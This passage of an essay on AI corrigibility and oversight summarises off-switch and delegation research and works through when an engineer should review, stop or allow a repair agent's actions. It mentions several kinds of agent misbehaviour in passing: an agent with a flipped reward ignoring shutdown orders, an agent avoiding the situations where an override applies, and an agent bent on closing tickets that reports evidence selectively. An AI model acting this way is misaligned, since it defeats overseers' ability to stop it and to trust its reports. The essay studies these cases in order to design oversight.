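*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a game in which a safe action earns 1 and a risky one is equally likely to earn 2 or lose 50. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the agent values the loss of 50 at +54. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if the order is to shut down. The loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5% of games, which is an average loss of 2.5 per game. Since the person can never earn more than 2, they lose on average whatever they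 do.

If the designers hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action, shut down any faulty agent, and earn 0.9 on average. Carey therefore favours an override that depends on one small, verified piece of code, so it works even if the prior or the reward is wrong. But the override fails if the agent can avoid the situations in which it applies, so the repair agent's stop command shouldn't run on a system the agent can reconfigure.

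*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates obedience from the agent's estimate of what people want. It proves that, across a broad class of problems, no single reward can meet all of a standard set of conditions for accepting correction. It instead gives safety its own rewards, which take priority over the task reward. An agent built this way should obey a stop order even when it is certain its repair is right.

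Milli and colleagues suggest a test that could show when an agent should rely less on its own judgment. If the robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot obeys too little and may do worse than one that always obeys. A model that includes irrelevant considerations is much safer, because it makes the robot obey more. In their simulations, the robot followed the first ten orders and checked how many its model could explain. If the model failed on more than a few, the robot kept obeying. This improved results when the model had omitted something and did no harm when it hadn't. Engineers could run the same check on the repair agent's first incidents on a new service.

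### Delegating to an agent that knows more

In the off-switch game, the person already knows whether the action is good, but the engineer overseeing the repair agent doesn't know whether the cause is A or B, and may know less about it than the agent does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side has information the other lacks.

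In their example, an agent has code that deletes files. The agent knows which version of the operating system the code was written for, and the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

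If the agent always asks but can't describe the code, the person's best policy is to approve it only when they have version 2, which gives an average of 1. If the agent runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, the average rises to 1.75. So an agent that shares the person's goals can be right to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. But if the agent can tell the person which version the code is for, the person can run it only when the versions match, and the average rises to 2.

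Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can share everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without any loss. Sharing only part of the information is less reliable, and can even make an optimal agent defer less. The repair agent should therefore send the engineer its records and the check's output along with its request, because an engineer who sees only "Approve repair A?" has little basis for an answer.

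If the overseer has no time to read all that, the question becomes how far to trust the agent. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should hand over every decision to an agent with the same values. The person must have what they call total trust. Whenever the person learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least t, the person must expect it to be at least t too:

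E_person[X | E_agent(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and threshold t

For an agent to qualify to make every decision, an overseer who hears, for example, that it is at least 97% sure of A must become at least 97% sure as well. If their values may differ, any act the overseer strictly prefers after learning the agent's beliefs and values must also be one the agent prefers. This requires near-perfect alignment, so few agents would qualify.

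Handing over one kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, a box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If Alice decided for herself, she would open it and get 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before choosing. If he shared Alice's values, his choices would give her an average of 2.33. But Bob values each outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, so his choices give her an average of only 1.92. If their values differed slightly less, Alice would do better to let Bob choose. An agent can also be worth using because it can reach better options, as a repair agent does if it can respond at night when no engineer is available.

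Sometimes the overseer should even prefer an agent that is less sure than they are. Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022), in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, consider a principal who delegates a choice to an agent that must pay for its own information. The principal benefits from the information without paying for it, and a less certain agent buys more. But an agent with very different beliefs looks for the wrong things. If the principal gives one of two states a probability μ, and both mistakes are equally bad, the best agent gives it:

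μ* = √μ / (√μ + √(1 − μ))

A principal at 70% should choose an agent at about 60%, and one at 90% (odds of 9:1) should choose an agent at 75% (odds of 3:1).

That result assumes an agent that can gather any kind of information, but the repair example shows the same trade-off. If A really causes 90% of failures, an agent that starts at 75% runs 3.3 checks on average instead of 1.9 and makes the wrong repair 1.9% of the time instead of 2.8%. An overseer who doesn't bear the cost of the checks would prefer this agent, but one who does shouldn't, because the total expected cost rises from 6.6 to 8.6.

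### Teaching a language model when to ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) turns the theory into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers, re-estimates the probabilities given each answer, and calculates the question's value of information. It asks the most valuable question if that value outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise it acts.

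The experimenters tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight, and shopping from a vague request. They compared the new procedure with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The new procedure matched or beat the best version of these alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the experimenters had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. The procedure also adjusted to the stakes. Each question carried the same penalty in the animal and disease games, but a correct diagnosis earned 10 and a correct animal only 1. In the disease game, questioning continued for several rounds after the confidence threshold would have ended it.

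The procedure did less well when questions were expensive, as Gemini's results on the two guessing games show.

| Cost of a question | Value-of-information procedure | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best alternative was never to ask. An agent with accurate estimates would do at least that well on average, so Gemini probably overestimated how much the answers would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

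An agent using this procedure can also ask too few questions, because it evaluates only one question at a time. In the repair example, it would start repair A without any check, even though the best plan begins with a check. The agent should also consider short sequences of questions.

### When a review is worth the delay

The overseer faces a similar calculation. A review is worthwhile when:

chance that the commitment is unjustified × share of errors that review catches × harm > cost of delay

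The decision to review a single repair should depend on the chance that the repair is wrong, since even a justified commitment can fail. If the delay does 2 units of harm, a wrong repair does 100 and review catches 70% of errors, review is worth the delay when that chance is above 2/(0.7 × 100), or about 3%.

After one result for A, the repair has a 2.7% chance of being wrong if the agent's prior is accurate, which is just below the threshold, and a 20% chance if the overseer's 50:50 prior is accurate. An overseer who sees even a 1% chance that the 50:50 prior is the accurate one should therefore review the repair.

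Incomplete tests usually leave several possibilities open. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent's prior is accurate and it read the check correctly, a 6% chance that A causes only half of these failures, and a 4% chance that the agent misread a result for B. The repair is wrong 2.7%, 20% and 31% of the time in these cases, or 4.9% overall, so the overseer should review it. The overseer can first read the check's output, which takes seconds and rules out the third case. That lowers the risk to 3.8%, which is still high enough to justify comparing the agent's prior with the records.

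| Change to the example | Review if the risk of a wrong repair exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9% |
| Review catches only 20% of errors | 10% |
| Delay costs 20 | 29% |
| Review also blocks 10% of correct repairs, costing 20 each time | 5.6% |
| A wrong repair costs 10,000 | 0.03% |

The catch rate is the easiest of these numbers to overestimate. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary will miss most errors in the records behind it. Engineers can measure the rate by mixing deliberately wrong repairs into the proposals reviewers see.

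Stopping the agent is better when the risk is high enough. Suppose an engineer can always find the cause, but the extra downtime adds a loss of 15. If a wrong repair loses 100, the overseer should allow the repair when the chance that it is wrong is below 2.9%, review it between 2.9% and 43%, and stop the agent above 43%. If a wrong repair loses 10,000, review is best only between 0.03% and 0.43%. An agent that is 97.3% sure should then either hand over to the engineer or run more checks. Both options would lead to about the same loss if the agent's prior is accurate.

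An overseer who suspects that the agent only wants to close the ticket can decide whether to allow this repair separately from what the agent may do in future. If the overseer has seen that the check points to A, repair A is just as likely to work whatever the agent's goal is. The overseer could allow it and still require approval for every later repair. They should also gather any further evidence themselves, because an agent with the wrong goal may report evidence selectively.

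### Irreversible repairs

The overseer may not know beforehand whether a wrong repair would do permanent damage, such as destroying customer data. If a wrong repair has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, the average loss is 595 and the threshold for review falls from 2.9% to about 0.5%.

Making the repair reversible is often better than reviewing it. Suppose a wrong repair would cause a loss of 10,000, and copying the database first costs 1 and would reduce that loss to 100. If the agent is 97.3% sure, the copy lowers the expected loss from a wrong repair from 270 to 2.7. The agent can then start almost immediately, and the overseer doesn't have to decide whether the agent's confidence was justified.

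When no copy is possible, the agent should treat silence from the overseer as a refusal. For a repair that engineers can easily undo, it could go ahead if nobody objects within a few minutes. Any change that would prevent engineers from intervening later, such as removing their access, counts as irreversible even if it does no immediate damage.

Waiting can also cause irreversible damage, so it isn't always the cautious choice. If a full disk will corrupt the data in ten minutes and a review takes twenty, the agent should first take a temporary step that prevents the damage, such as pausing new writes, and then ask about the repair.

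### Recording what would change the agent's mind

The overseer can also have the agent record its plan before it sees any evidence. The repair agent would write down its prior, its estimates of the costs, and what it will do after each result, such as checking again if one result favors B.

An engineer can check this plan against the stopping boundary before the incident becomes urgent. If the agent later departs from its plan, the overseer has a clear reason to review the repair. Writing the plan beforehand also makes it harder for the agent to dismiss an unwelcome result by calling the check unreliable afterwards.

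The plan should also cover the repair. Suppose the service recovers within five minutes after 95% of correct repairs and 10% of wrong ones. If it hasn't recovered by then, the odds on A fall from 36:1 to 2:1. A is still more likely, but the odds are now well below the boundary, so the agent should go back to checking. It could record in advance that it will pause the repair and run another check if the service hasn't recovered in five minutes.

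An agent with the wrong goal can write as sensible a plan as one with the right goal, so the overseer shouldn't treat the plan as proof of good intentions. But the overseer can test the plan's specific predictions. Engineers can give copies of the agent the results it listed as reasons to change course, and see whether the copies change course in the way it described.
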